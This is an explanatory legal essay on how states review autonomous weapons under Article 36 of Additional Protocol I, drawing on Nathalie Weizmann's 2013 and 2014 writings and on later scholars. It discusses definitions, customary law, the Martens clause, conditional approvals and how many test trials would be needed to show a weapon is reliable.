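# Nathalie Weizmann on the legal review of autonomous weapons under Article 36

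## Weizmann and the duty to review new weapons

Nathalie Weizmann is an international lawyer who has written about how states should check that new weapons, particularly autonomous ones, are lawful before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that adds rules for wars between states to the 1949 Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law, a process known as legal review. Each state reviews its own weapons. In a report on lethal autonomous robots reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a UN Special Rapporteur called the process "one of internal introspection, not external inspection".

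An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that selects and attacks targets by itself. With an ordinary weapon, the soldier who decides to fire makes much of the legal judgment. If software makes that decision instead, someone has to assess much earlier whether the software can make it lawfully, and the legal review is the existing procedure for doing so.

Weizmann studied science and law at McGill University and later international affairs in Geneva. According to Just Security's author page *Nathalie Weizmann*, she worked as a legal adviser for the ICRC at its headquarters and in the field, on subjects including detainees' rights and autonomous weapons, and represented it in the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations. She later became senior director of the Counterterrorism and Human Rights Project at Columbia Law School. In August 2026, the page listed her as Senior Legal Officer at OCHA, the UN office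 that coordinates humanitarian aid.

Two of Weizmann's texts discuss the review of weapons. The earlier one is a chapter on armed drones, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and International Law*, in *Hitting the Target* (2013), a collection edited by Michael Aaronson and Adrian Johnson. RUSI, a British defence think tank, produced the collection with the University of Surrey. The chapter is mainly about how the law governs drone strikes and has only a few short paragraphs on Article 36. Weizmann noted that the views were her own and not necessarily the ICRC's.

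The second text, "Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law", discusses the subject at length. The Geneva Academy published it as Briefing No. 8 in November 2014. It came out of the academy's project *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, on which Weizmann worked with Stuart Casey-Maslen and Milena Costas Trascasas. Weizmann wrote the briefing in a personal capacity, with a contribution from Costas Trascasas. Besides legal review, it covers the resort to force between states, policing, the conduct of hostilities and accountability. No later text by Weizmann on weapons review has been found.

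### The wording of Article 36

Article 36 requires a state to conduct a legal review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A means of warfare is a weapon, or equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, and a method is the way a force uses it. The four stages run from the study of an idea to the weapon's entry into service, so a review that begins only when the weapon is finished is late. Under the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the main handbook on the subject, a state must also review a weapon that it buys off the shelf, and "new" means new to that state, even if other armies have used the weapon for decades. The guide also calls for a review when a state modifies a weapon it has already approved, or joins a treaty that may affect the legality of one it already owns.

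The state must then determine whether using the weapon would break the law "in some or all circumstances". Poison is the guide's example of a weapon that is unlawful in itself. Most weapons are lawful in themselves but can be used unlawfully, as when a force aims an accurate missile at a market instead of a barracks. A review can therefore end in refusal, approval, or approval with limits on where and how forces may use the weapon. The ICRC reads "in some or all circumstances" as covering a weapon's normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused and no reviewer could consider every abuse in advance. The review of an autonomous weapon therefore depends a good deal on what its designers and commanders expect it to do, which is harder to establish than the expected use of a rifle.

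Article 36 requires a reviewer to test the weapon against the Protocol and against "any other rule of international law applicable" to the state. These other rules include weapons treaties the state has joined, customary law, and law from outside the field of armed conflict. Two states can therefore review the same anti-personnel mine and correctly reach different answers if only one of them has joined the 1997 convention banning such mines. Human rights law may also apply. As Weizmann explained in 2013, it governs the use of force outside armed conflict, where officials may use lethal force only if milder means will not work. A weapon that satisfied the law of war on a battlefield could fail that stricter test in a police operation.

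Article 36 does not specify how a state should organise its reviews, and Weizmann noted that each state sets up its own mechanism. She wrote that a reviewer needs the weapon's technical description and evidence of its actual performance and its effects on health and the environment.

Weizmann's 2013 chapter sets out three rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Most of the difficult questions about autonomy arise from these rules.

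- Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect as a side effect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions require constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing means and methods that keep civilian harm down, and calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

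The duty to call off an attack is directly relevant to autonomous weapons. A crew watching a target on a screen can abort if a bus drives into view. If nobody can reach the weapon after launch, either the machine must detect the bus or the commander must have ruled out the situation beforehand.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon system

Definitions also differ on whether a person can still step in. The 2014 briefing defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without a human override. The better-known American definition, from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, first issued in 2012, covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". A 2023 revision removed the word "human", but this has little effect because, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy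 on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), the new text defines an operator as a person.

The two definitions sound similar but differ over a large class of weapons, those that fire on their own while an operator watches and can stop them. The Pentagon counts these as autonomous because nobody needs to act after activation, while Weizmann does not, because a human can still override them. The 2012 American definition, quoted in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, explicitly includes human-supervised systems "designed to allow human operators to override operation of the weapon system". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that the revised definition kept them under the name "operator-supervised".

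The US Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), allows human-supervised systems to select and engage targets other than people to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, shows why the difference between the American definition and Weizmann's matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), the legal scholar Russell Buchan describes it as making the final decision to engage by itself, which would put it inside the American definition. Whether it met Weizmann's would depend on whether its crew can stop an interception.

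A weapon can also change category without any change in its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed them as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator in practice still decides whether to attack each target. The drones are therefore capable of working as operator-supervised weapons but are used as semi-autonomous ones, and a new operating manual could make them operator-supervised in use as well. By contrast, the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025, can reportedly find, choose and strike targets with no operator involved, which would satisfy both definitions.

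Article 36 applies to any new weapon, means or method of warfare, and does not contain the word "autonomous". The duty to review therefore does not depend on which definition of autonomy a state prefers, and a state cannot escape it by adding an off switch. In 2013 Weizmann called for legal review of military drones whose crews, as she described them, activated, directed and fired the weapons. Those drones are not autonomous under any definition. The US Department of Defense likewise required legal reviews of both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. For the less conventional systems that need approval from senior officials, it allowed the other conditions to be waived in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

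Under Weizmann's definition, nobody can override an autonomous weapon, so her conclusions about such weapons do not automatically apply to the supervised systems that the Pentagon also calls autonomous weapons.

### Which states the duty binds

The treaty obligation in Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel, which both make advanced weapons, have not joined, so it matters whether another source of law obliges them to review new weapons.

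Weizmann wrote in 2013 that the requirement "arguably applies to all states", whether or not they are party to the Protocol. Both the wording and the reasoning closely follow the ICRC's 2006 guide. The ICRC called it a truism that states may not use illegal weapons, and inferred that a state acting in good faith must find out whether its new weapons are legal. This is hard to fault as practical advice, but the legal argument has a gap. A state could in principle avoid using unlawful weapons without ever holding a formal review, by buying only familiar equipment or by being lucky. A duty to review therefore needs some further legal basis, so "arguably" is a fair qualification.

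The usual proposed basis for such a duty is customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. A customary rule exists where states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In the 2014 briefing, Weizmann reported that Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, and William Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, support a customary duty to review. She also reported that the ICRC's large study of customary humanitarian law did not find one. These positions do not settle the question that her "arguably" had left open.

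Buchan explains why it is difficult to settle whether the duty of review is customary law. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, its members' conduct shows only that they are complying with the treaty. The conduct of non-members is better evidence, but few non-members are left. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, after the jurist Richard Baxter. International courts have sometimes avoided the problem by treating very wide membership as itself a sign of custom, particularly where the same rule appears in successive treaties. That helps the case for Article 36, since the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small explosive projectiles, already contained a duty of review.

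Buchan still sees two obstacles to a customary rule. First, few of the Protocol's members appear to carry out reviews, so there is little evidence of a practice that all states regard as binding. Second, he identifies only two non-members that conduct reviews, the United States and Israel, and neither accepts a legal duty to do so. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal review was the best way to keep unlawful weapons out of use, but noted that Article 36 did not bind it. Customary law requires both the practice and a belief that it is legally required. On this evidence, the case for a customary rule as broad as Article 36 is weak, despite any support it has among scholars.

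A narrower argument looks more promising. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. In 2019 the ICRC said that a duty to review new weapons also follows from this article. Buchan agrees, since a state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it sends out weapons without checking whether its forces can use them lawfully. But he accepts legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja's warning that it would be "fallacious" to treat this duty as identical to the one in Article 36. The Article 1 duty requires a review before a weapon is fielded, but not while it is being studied or developed, and the review covers only humanitarian law, not human rights law or other international law.

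For a state outside the Protocol, the difference in timing could matter more. A review just before fielding comes after engineers have decided what the machine may do without a person, when changing the design is expensive and rejecting the weapon is even more expensive. On timing, American policy goes further than the narrower duty, at least for some weapons. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive requires a preliminary legal review of autonomous systems outside a few listed uses before formal development, and another before fielding. That is close to what Article 36 would require, but the Pentagon can amend the directive on its own. A White House memorandum that Just Security discussed in July 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

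## What a review of an autonomous weapon must decide

Lawyers who write about reviews broadly agree on the order of the questions. The reviewer first asks whether Article 36 covers the item, then looks for rules about that particular kind of weapon, and then applies the general rules for all weapons. The ICRC's 2006 guide adds a question about the principles of humanity for cases where no rule applies. Covering all the questions matters more than their order. According to the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, Lieutenant Marie Van Hoofstat, a legal adviser at Belgium's defence ministry, put the specific rules last when she described the Belgian approach at a 2016 round table. In Buchan's view, Article 36 does not require reviewers to assess a weapon's efficiency, cost or ethics.

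### Whether Article 36 covers the item

Weizmann's account of legal review covers both weapons and the way forces use them. Reviewing use is essential for an autonomous weapon, because a gun guarding an empty airstrip raises very different legal problems from the same gun patrolling a town. Lawyers disagree about how much of that use a reviewer should examine. The ICRC includes tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures. Buchan limits methods of warfare to the "structural" use of a weapon, such as sending drones in swarms, and leaves out the techniques that soldiers choose in the field. The disagreement probably matters less for autonomous weapons than for rifles, because engineers have already written much of the technique into the software.

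Reviewers must also decide which components count as part of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland, whose joint paper Buchan quotes, treat a targeting sensor as part of the missile system that depends on it. Buchan applies the same reasoning to Iron Dome and counts the whole system as one weapon, because it detects and intercepts a rocket in one unbroken sequence.

Decision-support systems, which inform a human decision without carrying out the attack, are a harder case. Buchan considers three that Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. Gospel picks out buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human analysts vet the suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and people decide whether to attack, so none of the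 three is an autonomous weapon under Weizmann's definition or the Pentagon's.

Buchan nevertheless counts all three as means of warfare because they help operators find people and structures to attack, which directly affects Israel's offensive capability. He does not think it matters that a person makes the final decision. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps military aircraft and ships navigate. He relies on a test from other scholars, under which a surveillance system needs review if it collects and processes information for targeting.

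This line is useful but less clear than it looks. A bomber that cannot navigate cannot attack, so navigation software also affects offensive capability in an ordinary sense. Lavender's output differs from a navigation program's because it helps to choose the target. A terrain map could cross the line if someone later fed it into a targeting program, so a reviewer has to find out where a system's output goes as well as what the system does. Klaudia Klonowska, another scholar whom Buchan cites, reasons differently and concludes that such systems need review because they amount at least to methods of warfare.

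The choice of category can affect whether a state reviews a system at all. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", not means and methods more generally. Under his reasoning about Iron Dome, the analysts who vet Lavender's suggestions would break the link between the software and the bomb. A state that limits its reviews in the same way could then conclude that a system like Lavender, which influences who is killed, needs no legal review.

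A state may also have to review software again after approving it, if the software is materially changed. Buchan gives the example of a program that passively defends a state's own networks. Modifying it to pursue attackers into enemy networks is a material change that requires a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel is not.

### Rules on particular weapons

The second question is whether international law already bans or restricts this kind of weapon. The ICRC's list of treaties for reviewers begins with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 and includes the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers. These bans apply regardless of who or what fires the weapon. A robot that released chlorine on enemy soldiers would be unlawful because of the chlorine, so a reviewer would not need to examine its software.

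None of these treaties prohibits autonomy as such. In the 2014 briefing, Weizmann identified Article 2(2)(c) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions as the only treaty provision that then set conditions for an autonomous weapon. The convention, adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter small bombs over an area. The treaty text published by the Parliament of Australia defines a cluster munition as one designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It then excludes certain munitions from the definition, including those built to avoid both indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. To qualify for this exclusion, a munition must meet all five conditions, which appear in *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010):

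- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The third condition explains Weizmann's interest in the provision. A submunition of this kind finds its target after release, when no one can choose a different one. The treaty's drafters treated this ability as a safeguard, since a submunition that seeks out one vehicle should do less indiscriminate damage than one that explodes wherever it lands.

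The exclusion only takes these munitions outside this particular ban, and using them can still be unlawful under the general rules. The third condition requires a single target object but doesn't require it to be military. A submunition that reliably homed in on buses could therefore meet all five conditions, and a reviewer would have to reject it on other grounds.

New treaty rules could change the answer to this second question. Some states let their reviewers consider likely future law. The ICRC explains that this helps those states avoid buying a weapon that a treaty may soon prohibit. Buchan thinks the practice is sensible policy but that Article 36 does not require it. The practice is especially relevant to autonomous weapons because states are discussing a treaty on them.

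### General prohibitions

If no specific rule settles the matter, the reviewer turns to prohibitions that apply to all weapons. Additional Protocol I forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It also forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

According to Weizmann, a reviewer judges unnecessary suffering mainly by looking at the weapon itself, and indiscriminateness mainly by looking at how well the system recognises targets. A bullet causes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer fires it. For the first prohibition, the ICRC tells reviewers to weigh factors such as the size of the wound, the likely death rate and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the injury against the weapon's military purpose. If an autonomous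 vehicle carries an ordinary machine gun, much of that evidence should already exist. For the second, the evidence includes the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, and a new autonomous system may have no useful predecessor for comparison.

Buchan discusses an autonomous weapon that uses incendiary munitions. In his view, the rule on unnecessary suffering prevents its use against people but not against objects, so a reviewer should permit it to attack only structures or vehicles with nobody in them. The munition's lawfulness then depends partly on whether the system can tell that a vehicle is empty or a commander can establish this before launch. The warhead also affects whether an attack is indiscriminate. Even if a weapon identifies an enemy truck perfectly, it may be unlawful to use in a crowded street if its blast destroys the whole street.

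*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, adds that using an autonomous weapon would most likely be unlawful if people could not sufficiently foresee its operation, behaviour and effects. This standard is demanding for a system that reacts to its surroundings, and whether tests can supply the necessary evidence is a separate problem.

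The Protocol also prohibits a weapon if a state intends it, or can expect it, to cause environmental harm that is widespread, long-term and severe all at once. The ICRC asks reviewers to consider how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage would be. Autonomy probably changes this part of a review less than the others, since the damage comes largely from the munition. But autonomy could matter if the system selected how many munitions to fire or whether to strike a target such as a fuel depot.

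The role of human rights law is less settled. In April 2015, a British organisation called Article 36, after the treaty provision, asked speakers at a UN meeting how human rights law could be relevant to a weapons review. The meeting was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The next day, the U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) partly answered the question. The delegation expected human rights law and national law to play a vital role in discussions about developing and using such weapons for law enforcement, border control and crowd control.

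Buchan goes further and applies human rights law to military systems that watch people. Suppose an army uses AI to monitor a densely populated city for threats. The law of war permits forces to gather information and sometimes requires it, because they need to know who is a civilian. But a reviewer would have to ask whether the right to privacy applies abroad, whether combatants have it, and, if the state is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, whether mass surveillance meets the European Court of Human Rights' eight-part test. Buchan does not think a reviewer would necessarily have to reject such a system. The reviewer could require commanders to consider limiting the scope, duration and intensity of the surveillance.

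The reviewer has to assess only a weapon's normal or expected use. This includes an autonomous weapon's own mistakes, though the reviewer need not predict deliberate abuse. If the system is likely to confuse farm tools with rifles where the army plans to use it, the reviewer must count that error as part of its expected performance, because nobody has misused the system when it shoots a farmer. The reviewer must also count harm that follows from a system's purpose. Where's Daddy? tracks targets to their homes, so danger to their families is part of its normal use.

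### The Martens clause

Some critics of autonomous weapons think passing all these tests is not enough. They rely on the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it in 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies, and Additional Protocol I contains a modern version.

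Weizmann held that the Martens Clause should guide reviews. The ICRC also tells reviewers to consider it, and says that a weapon not covered by existing rules would be contrary to the clause if it inherently violated the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. It notes that the International Court of Justice affirmed in its nuclear weapons opinion that the clause still applies.

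Human Rights Watch draws a much stronger conclusion in *Heed the Call* (2018), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both parts of the clause. It defines these as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which is a broader test than Weizmann's absence of a human override. On humanity, it argues that a machine feels no compassion and cannot exercise judgment in complicated situations, and that even if it protected lives adequately, it would reduce its human targets to objects. On public conscience, it cites opinion surveys, open letters from experts and the positions of governments.

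The evidence about governments is mixed. As of July 2018, Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a preemptive ban and more than 100 that wanted some legally binding instrument, which need not be a ban. Human Rights Watch argues that the emerging consensus for meaningful human control amounts to a ban on weapons that lack it, but this depends on states agreeing about what meaningful control requires.

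In a statement to a CCW meeting, Human Rights Watch (2014) also pointed out that concern about the Martens clause had done much to bring about the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. This precedent is good evidence that the clause can persuade states to make law, but weaker evidence that a reviewer can refuse a weapon on the basis of the clause alone, since states banned the lasers by adopting a new protocol.

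Buchan argues that the clause helps lawyers interpret other rules but is not a separate test. He acknowledges that treating it as a separate test would severely restrict AI weapons that target people autonomously, but finds that state practice does not support this reading. He quotes the American delegation's 2015 statement that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon". The United States took the same position on cluster munitions, but accepted that humanity and public conscience could be relevant to discussing the ethics of war.

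Much of the dispute is about what it means for existing law not to "cover" a weapon. Human Rights Watch argues that the Martens clause applies because no treaty specifically addresses fully autonomous weapons. But the general rules on distinction and indiscriminate weapons apply to every weapon, and in 2019 the states in the CCW discussions agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous ones. If general rules count as coverage, a reviewer will hardly ever need to consider the clause. The ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons* places the clause after both specific and general rules, only for cases where neither treaty nor customary humanitarian law provides an answer.

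Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2018 that experts disagree about the clause's legal force. In its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), its representative Mary Wareham described the clause as creating a legal obligation to take ethical concerns into account. A reviewer could meet that obligation and still approve the weapon. Weizmann's more modest position, that the clause should guide the review, is easier to defend because little state practice supports an independent prohibition. The clause could, for instance, support a stricter reading of the certainty required before a system treats a person as a combatant.

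### Approval, refusal or conditions

According to the ICRC, if a review finds that the law prohibits a weapon, the state should stop developing or buying it. If the problem arises only in some situations, the reviewer can approve the weapon with restrictions on its use, or demand changes to its design before approving it. Any restrictions should go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, so that they reach the people who will use the weapon.

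Buchan gives an example of how this could work. He imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects and engages targets according to programmed criteria. In tests, it distinguishes accurately between combatants and civilians when it travels slowly over stable ground in good weather. It does far worse when it travels fast over unstable ground in bad weather. Buchan suggests giving commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in conditions where it can comply with the principle of distinction. A reviewer could turn the test results into conditions such as these:

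- The vehicle may engage targets only below the highest speed at which it performed accurately in tests.
- Commanders may send it only over types of ground on which testers found it accurate.
- Commanders may launch it only if the forecast is good for the whole mission, and it must stop firing if the weather worsens.
- Nobody may extend these limits, or change the sensors or targeting software, without a further review.

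The first two conditions and the forecast requirement follow directly from Buchan's example. A sensible reviewer might add the others as precautions. The results he describes show that the vehicle works well when speed, ground and weather are all favourable and badly when all three are unfavourable, but they don't show how it performs at low speed in the rain. A cautious reviewer would therefore approve only the combination that succeeded. The reviewer would also need evidence about wounded and surrendering soldiers, because the law protects them and a test of whether the weapon can tell combatants from civilians could miss them.

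Some of these conditions are easier to enforce than others. Engineers can build in a speed limit, but a rule about the weather depends on a forecast or on the vehicle detecting fog. With a supervised vehicle, an operator could switch off the gun when visibility fell. Nobody can do that with an autonomous weapon as Weizmann defined it, so the vehicle must stop by itself or the mission must be short enough for the forecast to stay accurate.

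Buchan lists broader limits for AI systems whose behaviour developers cannot adequately explain or predict. A reviewer might allow such a system only for defence, only in stable surroundings or only under direct human control at all times. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to refuse the weapon. Human Rights Watch doubts that limiting where the weapons are used can be enough, because it would not stop them from spreading to less scrupulous users or protect the dignity of the people they target.

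### Judging an attack in advance

A more basic objection to conditional approval is that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to particular attacks, and a lawyer who examines a prototype years earlier cannot know the circumstances of each one. The organisation Article 36 told the 2015 CCW meeting that humans must apply these rules attack by attack, and that machines do not make legal judgments. Buchan gives an example of how much context can matter. A soldier who fires blindly into a wood after hearing a rustle probably commits an indiscriminate attack, but probably does not if the wood is in enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an ambush planned from it.

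The ICRC accepts that commanders normally apply these rules case by case. The reviewer has the narrower task of deciding, from the weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects, whether forces will be able to use it lawfully in certain foreseeable situations. Autonomy makes this early judgment more important because, as Boulanin and colleagues explain, people can decide to use force further in advance with an autonomous weapon than with a traditional one, based on assumptions about the circumstances when it strikes. A reviewer can ask where those assumptions are likely to hold.

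Weizmann contrasts static, uncluttered settings with populated, changing ones. Suppose an autonomous gun watches a fenced strip of desert for an hour. If no civilians live nearby and the fence keeps travellers out, a reviewer can predict much of what the gun will encounter. The expected civilian harm is close to zero, so nobody has to weigh it against the military value of each target. In a town, a reviewer cannot weigh the two in advance, because people move between homes, shops and military positions, and the value of destroying a particular vehicle may change within an hour.

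Most real settings fall between the desert and the town. A reviewer could place a weapon on this scale using four factors that Article 36 identified as reducing a user's control over the weapon's effects: longer operation, a wider area, broader indicators for recognising targets, and more people and objects that match those indicators. An approval can limit duration and area relatively easily, but the number of matching people and objects can change after launch, for example if refugees start using a road that had been empty.

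This approach works best if humanitarian law regulates only the effects of an attack. Boulanin and colleagues found that states and experts disagree on this point, and that some think the law also requires humans to make certain evaluations and judgments. On that view, an autonomous attack in an empty desert might still be unlawful because no human had made those judgments. Current law gives no general answer about what type and degree of human involvement it requires.

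Buchan replies that a review should inform commanders and leave the judgment of individual attacks to them. For Where's Daddy?, he would have the reviewer warn that strikes on homes risk excessive civilian harm. Commanders would have to assess that harm carefully before each attack and consider waiting until fewer civilians were present or using a smaller munition. This answer is convincing for a decision-support system, because a person decides on every strike and can act on the warning. With an autonomous weapon in Weizmann's sense, the commander's last chance to act on the warning is at launch. The reviewer therefore has to state how long and over what area commanders can rely on the approval, and the commander has to judge whether conditions will stay within those limits until the weapon stops.

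## Why testing and predictability are the weak point

To tell commanders how far they can rely on an approval, a reviewer needs evidence of how the weapon behaves within the approved limits. Most of that evidence has to come from tests. In the 2014 briefing, Weizmann replied to Schmitt that she doubted tests could always provide it.

Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013) replied to Human Rights Watch, which had called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons because they appeared incapable of complying with humanitarian law. Schmitt accepted that some of these weapons might violate the law but denied that all of them would. He wrote that lawyers must judge both the systems and their use "on a case-by-case basis". He also thought a ban was premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage.

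Weizmann answered that a complex autonomous system may be hard to test and therefore unpredictable. Schmitt may still be right about the law, since a lawyer can review systems one at a time and reject those with too little evidence to support them. But his approach is reassuring only if reviewers can usually reach an informed judgment, and Weizmann gave a reason to think they can't for the most complex systems.

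Schmitt's narrow idea of a review makes the problem look smaller than it is, because even his review needs the evidence that Weizmann was worried about. He left out proportionality and precautions because they depend on the circumstances of each attack. Yet the US Air Force rules he quoted still require the reviewer to ask whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. Testers can answer that for a bomb by measuring how far it lands from the aim point. For a weapon that picks its own targets, the answer depends on whether the software recognises a military objective everywhere the weapon may operate.

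This is unfamiliar work for reviewers. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) point out that the reviewer of an ordinary weapon presumes its human operator will comply with the law. Reviewers cannot make that presumption about software.

Weizmann used the same point about testing in her discussion of accountability, where it matters because criminal responsibility often depends on what a person knew or should have known. Schmitt argued that humans remain responsible for autonomous weapons. In his example, an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a system that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two are mixed. His argument is convincing if the operator knows about the defect. If the weapon passed its tests and then failed in a situation nobody had tried, it is much less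 clear whom a court could convict. A commander who knew the tests were limited might still be at fault for launching the weapon, which is a good reason for the review to record what the testers left out.

### The Air Force study behind the argument

Weizmann cited a 2010 U.S. Air Force study for the claim that tests can cover only an "insignificantly small fraction" of the situations a system would meet in the real world. Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, led the study, *A Vision for Air Force Science & Technology During 2010-2030*, which is better known as "Technology Horizons".

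Weizmann's paraphrase differs slightly from the U.S. Air Force's original wording, which refers to a fraction of "possible input states", meaning the different combinations of data that could reach the system. Two pictures of the same street that differ by one pixel are different input states but show the same situation. A tester could therefore miss nearly all the input states and still cover most of the kinds of street that matter. However, software may react differently to two pictures that look the same to a person, so the tester can't assume that one street represents all the others like it. The paraphrase is reasonable as a warning, but it makes the gap in testing sound easier to measure than it is.

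In its 2010 study, the Air Force called highly adaptive autonomous systems "inherently unverifiable by today's methods" and concluded that nobody could certify them for any but comparatively trivial uses. It based this on the number of possible inputs and gave no test results. It thought that even a basic theoretical understanding of the problem might take most of a decade or longer. The study supports this conclusion only for highly adaptive systems. A simpler machine that reacts to a few measurements, such as the speed and height of an incoming missile, is much easier to test.

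The Air Force wanted more autonomy and used the study to set out where to spend research money. Asked where extra funding should go, Dahm told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the highest priority was finding ways to certify and trust autonomous systems. The Air Force had little reason to invent an obstacle to weapons it wanted, though a research programme does have some reason to stress how much research remains. The study is good evidence that military engineers took the problem seriously, but it is of little use for judging how much a test programme would miss today.

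The Air Force also worried that adversaries might gain an advantage by fielding highly autonomous systems without verifying them, since building such systems is far easier than certifying them. This matters for legal review too, because a state that waits for proper evidence could come under pressure to accept less of it.

Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency made a similar point eight years later, at a 2018 event on weapons reviews. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), he said that perfect predictability is impossible for autonomous weapons. He explained that they work only within their "design space", the context their designers had in mind, and soon become unpredictable outside it. He still wanted extensive testing and competent operators. On this account, a weapon's predictability depends on the conditions, so a reviewer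 has to ask under which conditions it is predictable enough.

### How many trials a reviewer would need

A simple calculation, which comes from neither Weizmann nor the Air Force, gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a weapon misidentifies a target with probability *p* each time it makes a decision. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If testers see no errors, the highest error rate they cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the value of *p* that solves

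(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

To show that *p* is below 0.001, or one error in a thousand decisions, testers need about 2,995 trials without a mistake. If the weapon makes one mistake, they need roughly 4,740 trials. With only 300 error-free trials, they could claim only that the rate is below about one in a hundred.

That is manageable for one set of conditions. But suppose five factors affect the weapon's performance, such as weather, light, terrain, its own speed and the number of people nearby, and each has four levels. There are then 4^5, or 1,024, combinations. Testers would need about 3.07 million trials to meet the standard separately in each one. Narrowing the permitted use greatly reduces that number, as the table shows.

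| Permitted use | Settings | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| All five factors fixed at one level | 1 | 2,995 |
| Weather, terrain and speed fixed; light and people vary | 16 | 47,920 |
| All five factors vary | 1,024 | 3,066,880 |

The middle row resembles a conditional approval for Buchan's armed vehicle, with limits on speed, terrain and weather. Such an approval cuts the testing by a factor of 64 without improving the weapon.

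Testers could also mix the settings together and run 2,995 trials in total, but that would only measure the average error rate. If all 1,024 settings were equally common, a weapon could fail every time in one of them, such as a crowded street at dusk, never fail in the others, and still have an average error rate just under one in a thousand.

These numbers depend on three assumptions. The trials have to be independent, and 3,000 frames from one video of one truck are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. They have to be representative, which is hard to achieve with volunteers in clean uniforms on a test range. And the system must stay the same throughout. Real programmes will break all three assumptions to some degree, which usually makes the evidence weaker than it would be if the same number of trials had met them.

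Simulation is the obvious way to run millions of trials. Testers can vary the fog, the light and the crowd without putting anyone in danger. But simulated trials are only informative to the extent that the weapon makes the same mistakes in the simulator as it would outside, and testers need real trials to check that. Simulation is probably most useful for finding the conditions in which the weapon performs badly, so that testers can focus their limited live trials there. Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, recommends something similar in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). He suggests that reviewers test each targeting function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, which may show that the weapon can perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another.

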